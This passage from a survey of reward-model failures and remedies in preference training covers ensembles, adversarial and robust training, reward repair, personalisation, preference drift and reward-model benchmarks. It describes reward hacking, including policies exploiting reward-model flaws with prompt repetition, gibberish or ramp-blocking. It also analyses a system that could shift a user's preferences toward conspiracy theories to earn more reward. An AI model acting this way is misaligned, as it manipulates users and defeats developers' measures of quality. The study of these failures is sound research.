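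Eisenstein and colleagues think this happens because ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds a formal reason not to expect much from larger ensembles. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and the policy approaches the one that would be best for the members' average reward. A bias the members share remains in that average, however many members there are. The same applies when a user's taste changes, because models trained on her old choices will all give high scores to what she used to like.

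Newer ensemble methods mostly reduce the computing resources needed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single network three scoring layers instead of training three networks, and reports much less overoptimisation than with one reward model. Sharing a network probably reduces the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found valuable. Consistent with this, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a finding that ensembles whose members have their own LoRA weights resist reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differ only in the final layer.

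Another way to reduce the computation is to merge the models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights, so the policy trains against one model of ordinary size. This works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually have weights close enough that their average also performs well, which is not normally true of unrelated networks. Ramé and colleagues report that, on a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

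However, the method depends on shared pretraining, so it can't use the variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Any error the members inherit from that pretraining is likely to remain after averaging.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training builds caution into the reward model itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the available comparisons. To protect against changes in prompts, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead minimise the highest average loss over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training data.

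In practice, the method reweights the comparisons within each small batch. With ten comparisons, each starts with a weight of 0.1. If $\rho = 0.2$, the method may move a total weight of 0.2. It therefore takes all the weight from the two easiest comparisons and gives it to the hardest, which ends up with 0.3. The reward model then takes a training step with these weights.

Mandal and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench. Average accuracy rose from 72.3 per cent with ordinary training to 72.9 with $\rho = 0.2$, a gain within the margin of error. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent, while accuracy on difficult chat fell from 45.0 to 42.5. At $\rho = 1$, average accuracy fell to 46.4 per cent. With that setting, all the weight in a batch can go to its hardest comparison, which may be hard only because the label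 is wrong.

The same idea worked somewhat better for DPO. Accuracy rose from 61.1 to 64.4 per cent on one unfamiliar dataset with $\rho = 0.4$, and from 69.2 to 70.6 per cent on another with $\rho = 0.8$. But $\rho = 0.4$ slightly lowered accuracy on the second dataset, and a developer would have to choose $\rho$ without knowing the target. The method also only reweights existing comparisons. If optimisation leads to a kind of response that none of them contains, the worst case in the training data may be very different from the worst case in use.

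### Searching for the errors first

Adversarial training looks for responses that a policy might exploit and adds them to the training data before the real policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate policy for this search. That policy earns a high reward when the target reward model scores its response above a threshold and a second reward model scores it very low. The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree most. They pair about 1,000 of these with ordinary responses, label the ordinary ones as preferred, and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

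The search also worked on leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the target model had given the worse response a higher score in 100 per cent of the sampled pairs for a Skywork model, 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79 per cent for a Nemotron model with 340 billion parameters. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Aouad and colleagues' gold model was a later relative of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, so people might reject some of the responses that receive high gold scores in such experiments.

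When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on real preference data, the hardened reward model allowed two to three times as many steps before the policy became worse than at the start. In their experiments with a gold model, the policy's best score improved only slightly. The main benefit is thus a wider safety margin, which is useful if nobody can tell exactly when to stop training. The method uses about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

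Bukharin and colleagues also measured how disagreement between reward models correlates with the gold score. The correlation was almost zero on ordinary responses (−0.05) but −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy, although the search had favoured responses with high disagreement. Penalising every disagreement in an ensemble may therefore add noise to ordinary training, but a large disagreement is a useful sign that a response is bad. Because the search looks for disagreement, it misses any bad response that both models overrate.

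*HARVE* (2026) starts from known failures instead. It introduces a test of 1,203 response pairs, in which one response is good and the other uses a known trick to raise its score. All eight reward models in the study failed badly on some of the 13 kinds of trick. The repair changes only the weights that turn a scalar model's internal state into a score. The method uses a small set of such pairs to find the directions in that state that accompany the tricks. It then removes the part of the weights that lies along those directions, using the same kind of split as ReCouPLe.

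The edit needs no further training, which helps when labels are scarce. It made the reward models more robust than fine-tuning did, and preserved their general ability. But removing a direction also removes anything useful that lies along it. A developer also has to recognise a trick before finding its direction. If all available reward models share an error, a person has to notice that a high-scoring response is bad.

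## Fifth view: preferences vary and change, so feedback has to continue

On the fifth view, no fixed preference model stays good enough for long, because the policy, the users and their preferences all keep changing. Most remedies for a failing model aim to produce a better one that developers can then leave alone. On this view, people have to keep giving feedback, and the practical problem is how to learn quickly from the little they give.

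### Labels that keep up with the policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a gradually falling rate, but in one test they collected them all at the start. Some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

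Their explanation is that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so clips from the beginning teach the reward model only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most of its points, so its games probably contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. In this test, a program generated the labels from the real game score, so neither careless annotators nor changing preferences can explain the result. The change in the policy was enough to make the early labels inadequate. However, early labels were enough for the simpler style tasks in the 2019 experiments with language models.

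### Repairing a reward function

If feedback has to continue, relearning the whole reward each time would be wasteful. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person wrote and correct only its errors. In one of their examples, the written reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway. A policy trained on it uses self-driving cars to block the entry ramp, because traffic moves faster when nobody can join.

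The method adds a learned correction $g$ to the original reward:

$$\hat{r}_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here $a$ is an action, and $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward. It then collects comparisons between runs of that policy and runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers, and fits $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

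Many corrections would fit the same comparisons. Suppose the original reward gives the ramp-blocking run 10 and the reference run 6, but a person prefers the reference run. Either adding 5 to the reference run or subtracting 5 from the blocking run would put the two in the right order. The method penalises corrections to the preferred run, so it mostly lowers the other run's reward. If the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the method penalises corrections to both runs. The penalties weaken over the rounds, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong. Without the penalties, the corrected reward was too high for the reference policy's mistakes, and performance was lower and less stable in all four test environments.

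The four environments were the motorway, lockdown rules for a pandemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. After two rounds of correction, the method was well ahead of every alternative in all of them except the motorway, where it was level with learning a reward from scratch. Its final policies matched or beat all the alternatives, and beat the reference policy in all four.

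Comparing against a reference policy seems essential. One alternative also learned a correction, but only from comparisons between runs of the current policy, and it did poorly even with many labels. If every run blocks the ramp, comparing runs can't show that leaving it open is better. The assistant that gives only Socratic answers has the same problem.

These experiments simulated the labels from the true reward, which never changed. The method therefore repaired an existing error in the learned reward, but nobody has shown that it can track changing preferences. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so a policy can still overoptimise a repaired reward.

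### Adapting to one person

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use a simple example to explain why personal reward models are needed. In it, 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49 per cent prefer another. A system that doesn't know who is asking can either always give the more popular answer, which disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, or alternate between the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows each person's preference can satisfy them all.

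Since few users will label enough comparisons for a reward model of their own, the usual solution is the one in *One Adapts to Any*, with shared scoring functions and a few personal weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, define user $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,B}R_B(x,y)$$

All users share the functions $R_1, \dots, R_B$, but each user $u$ has their own weights $w_u$, which can't be negative and add up to one. Training fits the functions and the weights together on comparisons from many users. When a new user arrives, we keep the functions fixed and use her comparisons to fit only her $B$ weights. In the simplest version, each function is a linear layer on top of an existing reward model. Barreto and colleagues use much the same structure and describe fitting a new user's weights as a simple classification problem.

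Suppose two shared functions score each answer, one for directness and one for probing questions. A direct framework scores 3 on the first and 0 on the second, and a Socratic answer scores 0 and 3. For a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the framework scores 1.5 higher overall, so she chooses it with a probability of 0.82. If the weights are reversed, the probability is 0.18. A new user is equally likely to have either set of weights, and the system assumes whichever set fits more of her choices. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

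| Labels from the new user | Chance of finding the right weights | Accuracy on her next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 70% |
| 3 | 91% | 76% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

Accuracy can't rise above 82 per cent because her choices are partly random. It comes close to that limit with five labels, but only because the shared functions leave just one thing to learn. With more functions, the system has more weights to estimate and needs more labels. If none of the functions captures directness, the system can't learn that she wants it, however many labels it gets.

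*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses active selection to reduce the number of labels, asking each new user about pairs for which the estimate of their weights is still uncertain. It also penalises large weights so that a few answers can't produce an extreme profile. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the preferences users share from those on which they differ, so that researchers can examine each separately.

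To learn the shared functions, it is better to ask many people than to ask a few people many times. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's loss on the training labels and its loss on the whole population. With $m$ raters who give $n$ labels each, and $m$ large, the bound is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

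The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More labels per person reduce only the first term. If both variances are 0.05 and the budget is 10,000 labels, the bound is three times smaller with 1,000 people giving 10 labels each than with 100 people giving 100 each. With 10,000 people giving one label each, it is seven times smaller than with 100 people.

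That last arrangement would be a poor choice in practice. This bound applies to a model fixed in advance, whereas a model that also has to learn each rater's weights needs several labels from the same person. When people agree, separate models for each person may also need more data than a shared model to become equally accurate.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

A personal model still assumes that the person stays the same. If she has given 40 labels and then changes her mind, the old labels will outvote the new ones for a long time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, address this for whole datasets by modifying DPO so that older comparisons count for less:

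$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

$T$ is the present time, $t_i$ is the time at which comparison $i$ was made, and $r$ is the implicit reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose there are 100 equally large batches of comparisons, $\gamma = 0.95$, and preferences changed after batch 80. The last 20 batches contain a fifth of the comparisons but carry about 65 per cent of the total weight. Ordinary DPO has no discount, so the outdated comparisons carry four times the total weight of the current ones, which it treats as noise.

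Son and colleagues simulated abrupt changes by labelling the older comparisons with one reward model and the newer ones with another. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, a 2023 language model. When the change was recent and affected most comparisons, discounting the older comparisons raised accuracy on the new preferences by as much as 20 points. Discounting did not lower accuracy when preferences had not changed. In another test, survey answers shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Accuracy was above 60 per cent with discounting and about 55 per cent without it. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

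The right discount $\gamma$ depends on when the change happened and how large it was. In some of the experiments, the researchers computed $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer would not usually know. But in a small synthetic test, any value from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy. Learning is also slower in theory when preferences change. For a given amount of change, the researchers' bound on the lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Halving the standard bounds for unchanging preferences takes only four times as much.

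The larger problem is that the discount applies equally to comparisons on every subject. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison made 50 batches before the latest one gets less than 8 per cent of the latest one's weight, even if it concerns factual accuracy, about which nobody has changed their mind.

### Forgetting only what has gone wrong

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a method meant to forget more selectively. In the paper's example, a user's preference about length flips while her preference about formality stays the same. The system should become uncertain about length and keep what it has learned about formality.

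PEARL chooses among several finished responses and learns the user's rating only for the one it shows. A small network with about 100,000 parameters predicts ratings between 0 and 1 from information about the user and the response. The language models that write the responses don't change. Besides the network, PEARL keeps a running error $\varepsilon_u$ for each user and an uncertainty matrix $A^{-1}$ for everyone. The matrix records how much experience the system has in each direction of the network's internal features. If $g_k$ is the feature vector of response $k$, the uncertainty about that response is $\sigma_k = \sqrt{g_k^{\top}A^{-1}g_k}$. Each interaction goes as follows:

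1. PEARL shows the response with the highest value of $\mu_k + 4\,\varepsilon_u\sigma_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating. A user whose ratings it predicts well gets the response with the highest prediction. A user whose ratings it has been getting wrong gets more unfamiliar responses.
2. The user gives a rating $r$, and the uncertainty along $g_k$ shrinks, as in standard methods.
3. If the error $|r-\mu_k|$ is larger than the user's running error, PEARL adds $\eta\,(r-\mu_k)^2 g_k g_k^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $\eta$ is a small constant. This raises the uncertainty again, but only along $g_k$. A cap keeps it from exceeding its starting level.
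4. The new running error is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error.

Suppose the only features are length and formality, each with an uncertainty of 0.20, and the user's running error is 0.10. PEARL shows her a long answer and predicts a rating of 0.9, but she gives it 0.1. A standard method would slightly reduce its uncertainty about length, to 0.196. With $\eta = 0.1$, PEARL raises that uncertainty to 0.32 and leaves its uncertainty about formality at 0.20. (The rise is much smaller with the default $\eta$ of 0.01.) The running error jumps to 0.59, so the system immediately explores more for her. A method with uniform forgetting would also become less certain about formality, and might try casual answers on her to relearn a preference it had already learned.

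Higher uncertainty changes which responses PEARL tries, but its predictions improve only when the network retrains, after every 1,000 interactions across all users.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on the part of PRISM in which users had rated four responses and their ratings differed clearly. PRISM doesn't record changes in users' preferences over time, so the researchers simulated one. After the initial training, they inverted all the ratings from a random share of users, so that each of these users' favourite response became their worst. The table gives average ratings after ten passes through the interactions. Greedy selection retrains in the same way as PEARL but always shows the response with the highest predicted rating. The fixed model never retrains.

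| Users flipped | PEARL | Greedy selection | Fixed model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| A quarter | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| Half | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| Three quarters | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When half the users' preferences were reversed, PEARL beat greedy selection by 4.0 points on a scale of 100. When three quarters were reversed, the fixed model scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing at random, because it kept showing most users what they now liked least. This is the strongest evidence for the fifth view, although the size of the effect depends on how extreme the simulated change was.

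Retraining accounts for most of the recovery. With half the users flipped, it added 6.0 points to the fixed model's score. Exploration added another 1.5, and restoring uncertainty in particular directions added 2.5. Methods with uniform forgetting did little or no better than the same kind of method without forgetting, and some did much worse. Two personalised reward models with frozen shared functions, including the one from *One Adapts to Any*, scored barely above random choice, though neither was designed for this task.

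The PRISM test doesn't reproduce the example of length and formality, because inverting all of a user's ratings reverses her preferences about everything, including factual accuracy. The change is partial only in that some users don't change. The ten passes are also unrealistic, since nobody rates the same responses ten times. Users averaged only about three interactions each, so the first pass is the better guide to what sparse feedback can achieve. After that pass, with half the users flipped, PEARL led greedy selection by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. It was 1.3 points behind with a quarter flipped and 4.7 points ahead with three quarters flipped.

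Directional forgetting seems to help mainly after abrupt changes. When the researchers spread the change over the first three passes, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy selection but only 0.2 points ahead of a version without directional forgetting. PEARL also needs numerical ratings, and its designers leave binary feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, and implicit signals to future work.

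### When the system changes what people want

Discounting and PEARL treat a user's latest preferences as the right target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an AI system can influence those preferences. A system rewarded for satisfying whatever people come to want may earn the most reward by making them want things that are easy to provide.

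Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a different reward function $R_\theta$ for each state of mind $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates them −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates the same material +100. Over three steps the total is $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting in which only one change of preferences is possible and it can't be reversed. If the changed preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

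A fixed reward model doesn't solve the problem. If a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Regular retraining may not help either, because a person the system has kept in one state of mind may ask to stay there. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives but creates others. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

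Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose, including satisfying people's initial preferences, their final ones, or those they would have had without the system. All eight either reward some unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

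These mathematical examples don't show how often real systems influence people in this way. PEARL is less exposed to this problem than a system that plans long conversations, because it chooses each response for its immediate rating and for what it can learn. But a flattering answer can earn a high immediate rating and still change the user.

One reply is to aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains how this could work when a person is only finding out what she wanted all along. This approach might help with Bob if he believes the theories because he is misinformed, but it does not help when someone is well informed both before and after the change, as the new chief executive may be. Carroll and colleagues add that even a well-chosen target can be self-defeating. Their example is Derek, who wants above all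 to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that helped him become a poet would turn him into someone who regretted it.

Another reply is that a system should follow only legitimate changes in preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that it should follow a change that reflects well-formed preferences, but perhaps not one that appears because people have stopped considering all the information in front of them. To apply this rule, developers need to know why a preference changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes governing how preferences develop, but concedes that the field has not agreed on how they should develop.

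The problem also affects whole populations. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system could have an incentive to make people more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social ties and a changing environment across a population. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change in ways those friends find acceptable, even without a theory of how to do it.

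The chief executive's taste changed because of her new job, and Bob's changed because of what the system showed him. The two cases look the same in a log of ratings, because in both the old predictions suddenly fail and the new choices are consistent with one another. PEARL would follow both changes. A developer could estimate the system's influence by giving a random group of users a version that doesn't adapt, and comparing how the two groups' preferences develop. Somebody would still have to decide how much influence is acceptable.

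## Do benchmark scores predict how a reward model behaves elsewhere?

Each of the five views suggests a different test. If missing comparisons cause the failures, a test should use comparisons from the target. If shortcuts cause them, it should change the shortcuts and keep the content the same. On the third view, a test should show what preference training added or destroyed, which elicitation and transfer metrics are meant to measure. On the fourth, the errors that matter appear only once a policy optimises against the model, and researchers usually measure them with gold models. On the fifth, the labels must be recent and come from the people concerned. A developer choosing among finished reward models often has only their scores on a public benchmark, which are easier to get. Such a benchmark is a fixed set of labelled responses on which anyone can test a model.

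### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the most widely used of these benchmarks. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher. The items fall into four groups: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. By early 2025 the leading models were right on at least 95 per cent of items.

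A reward model's score on RewardBench can rise without the model getting better at anything else. Most of RewardBench's prompts came from existing tests of language models, and developers can tune a reward model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, by keeping whatever training data raises the score. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), therefore uses mostly unpublished prompts. About 70 per cent come from real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers made sure that none overlapped with twenty common tests of language models.

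Reused prompts can also make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. If the benchmark shares prompts with the test of the finished policy, a reward model that has learned those prompts does well on both, so the resulting correlation doesn't show how well the benchmark predicts performance on new prompts.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in six areas. In five of them, the model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25 per cent. A wrong response may contain a factual error, go off topic or break an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one by a wider margin than separates the right answers from each other. A model that scores "red" at 2.0, "green" at 1.6 and "brown" at 1.5 ranks them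 correctly but loses credit because the gap between red and green is wider than the gap between green and brown. The overall score is the average of the six areas.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest overall score in the published results, at 84.1 per cent. It scored 98.4 on keeping to the topic but only 66.3 on following exact instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5 overall but beat Skywork on mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6. Both models date from 2025, so these figures don't show how the general models of late 2026 would do. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark. It develops written guidance for judges on 500 of the items and tests the judges on the rest, leaving out Ties, so it measures improvement only on questions of the same kind.

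Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The drop alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the new items are harder and random guessing scores lower. Comparing rankings is more informative. Among 17 reward models trained by Malik and colleagues, the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker among other developers' models, which suggests that some of them had been tuned to the original. For models not tuned to it, the original seems to rank almost as well as the new benchmark.

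### Selecting responses and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict usefulness. For best-of-n, one language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, which covered skills including mathematics, code, factual recall and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The average quality of these picks correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87, and accuracy on the factual items was the best single predictor. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, so the high correlation mostly reflects the difference between bad models and good ones, and is weaker evidence that the first model on the list will beat the fifth.

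Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used PPO to train a policy against each of 17 reward models. Each policy started from a version of Tulu 3, an open language model, that averaged 54.1 across nine tests. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that performed about the same, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained by DPO on the same preferences.

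Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than others when used in PPO. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even though the two, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, share a pretrained ancestor. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO. Other benchmarks also failed to predict these drops. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using a top model's recipe instead of downloading that model.

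They don't establish why the starting model matters so much. One clue is that reward models rank text from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. If the fourth view is right, a fixed benchmark should also predict PPO results less well than best-of-n results, because PPO changes the policy's responses.

### Rewording the benchmark

If a model's judgement is sound, its score shouldn't depend on the exact wording of the items. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the original RewardBench in 28 ways and tested ten of its leading models, seven scalar and three generative. They usually altered both responses in the same way, so the better response should have stayed better.

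Some alterations follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, adding spaces around punctuation or appending a random web address. Others imitate natural noise, with typing errors, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to a subject, such as renaming the variables in a program.

In one published example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, then among the best models on RewardBench, reversed its preference after a rewording that changed only a few words and kept the meaning. Few readers would change their verdict because a paraphrase turned "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Shark and dolphin".

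The mathematics items were also flawed, because every correct solution gave its final answer in a box and every wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer". In one item about the angles of a triangle, for example, the correct solution puts 76 degrees in a box, and the wrong one puts 90 degrees under the heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to as low as 73. A model that decided 22 per cent of the items by format alone, and judged the others with about 94 per cent accuracy, would score 95 before the swap and 73 after. Readers could not tell from the original score that format had decided more than a fifth of that model's items.

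The alterations reduced accuracy for scalar and generative models, large and small, in many cases to below 50 per cent. The harshest alterations caused most of the largest falls, and some of these alterations are debatable. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one, and a reader might reasonably take those comments as evidence. Falls caused by typing errors and paraphrases are harder to excuse. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations. The leading models had similar original scores, so small changes could reorder them, but a developer who relies on the ranking should know how easily it changes.

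### The price of consistency

Wu and colleagues also tried to train the problem away. Their method uses responses with a human rating $s$ instead of comparisons, and has a language model paraphrase each response $y$ into $\tilde{y}$. With $r$ for the reward model's score, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term penalises scores that differ from the rating. The second, the regulariser, penalises scoring the paraphrase differently from the original, and its weight, $\alpha$, was usually 10. Suppose the rating is 3, and the model scores the original at 3 and the paraphrase at 2. The first term is zero and the second is 10. If the model scored both at 2.5, it would be wrong about the original, but the loss would be only 0.25. The method can therefore make scores more consistent but less accurate, and the results show both effects.

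| Items | Standard: original | Standard: altered | Regularised: original | Regularised: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, regularisation reduced the fall in accuracy from 16.6 points to 8.7, which Wu and colleagues present as cutting the damage by roughly half. More than half of that improvement comes from the regularised model's lower accuracy on the original items, where it scored 4.2 points below the unregularised model. On the altered items, it scored 3.6 points higher. On Safety, it was less accurate on both the original and the altered items, so its smaller fall there is not an advantage. Wu and colleagues suggest that it was less accurate on Safety because the training data contained no safety examples.

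The regulariser helped with alterations that were absent from training. On Chat Hard, the average drop caused by alterations other than paraphrasing shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop caused by paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original ratings helped less.

Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and in some tests a policy then trained on those picks. Responses produced using the regularised model won up to 59 per cent of comparisons against those produced using the standard model. The Llama model that judged the comparisons had also written the paraphrases. If people agree with its judgements, some accuracy on the original benchmark was worth giving up, because part of that accuracy came from artefacts of the test.

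### When the right answer depends on the request

Unlike rewording tests, which assume that the right answer stays the same, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) changes the request so that the right answer changes too. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses to one prompt, written by language models in clearly different styles. The styles vary across five levels each of formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and any two of the four must differ by at least eight levels in total.

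Language models then wrote a new prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition goes with a terse, formal answer, and a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop goes with a long, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, for twelve prompts per case.

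In this design, each response is right for one situation and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50 per cent of the pairs right and picks the best of the four responses 25 per cent of the time. Favouring long or formal answers cannot raise its score.

Zhou and Li tested 24 models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, at 69.97 per cent. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was best at picking one response out of four, scoring 49.27 per cent when it had to rank all four at once. The small Skywork model scored 49.16 per cent. Zhou and Li counted a model as consistent when it gave the same full ranking for all three wordings of a prompt. The Skywork model did so in 58 per cent of cases and the large Qwen3 model in 16 per cent, so the larger model's size didn't make up for the instability of ranking all four responses at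 once.

RMGAP's situations and responses are all synthetic, and people inspected a fifth of the cases. Which style suits teenagers at a workshop, for example, is partly a matter of opinion. The test covers only preferences that the prompt reveals, and nobody has yet shown that a high score on it leads to a better policy.

### Testing where reward models disagree

Random test items are inefficient for comparing good models, which agree on most of them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the items on which two models disagree most and have only those judged. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For models $A$ and $B$ and responses $a_1$ and $a_2$, the disagreement is

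$$\Big|\big[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)\big] - \big[s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

If $A$ scores the responses 0.9 and 0.2 while $B$ scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the disagreement is $|0.7 - (-0.3)| = 1.0$. The two models rank the responses in opposite orders, so one model is wrong whichever response is better.

Luo and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from six existing tests, used a language model to make them more varied and complex, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 models. They compared ten reward models, which form 45 pairs, and kept the ten sharpest disagreements for each pair. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the resulting 450 items. On a sample of 200, its verdicts matched the majority of three researchers 94.5 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues then ranked the reward models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the wins between them. The ranking stayed much the same over five repetitions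 with new samples.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6 per cent of its items. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9 per cent. The method selects items on which at least one model is likely to be badly wrong, so this score doesn't mean that the model is wrong three quarters of the time in ordinary use.

Some of the disagreement may also be about taste. One item asks what will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth and that the animal's fate depends on the drop. The Skywork model chose the shorter response and Claude chose the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues count this as a bias towards short answers, but many readers would also prefer the shorter response. Claude, as the judge, was instructed to consider both conciseness and depth,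 and had to decide how to balance them. A reward model trained not to favour length could lose points on many such items without making a factual mistake.

The same method can select training data. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,500 pairs of this kind and reported an overall gain of 3.1 points on RewardBench 2. But their scores for the six areas rose by only about 1.2 points on average, and the score for keeping to the topic fell by 5.4 points.

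### Statistical tests for systematic weakness

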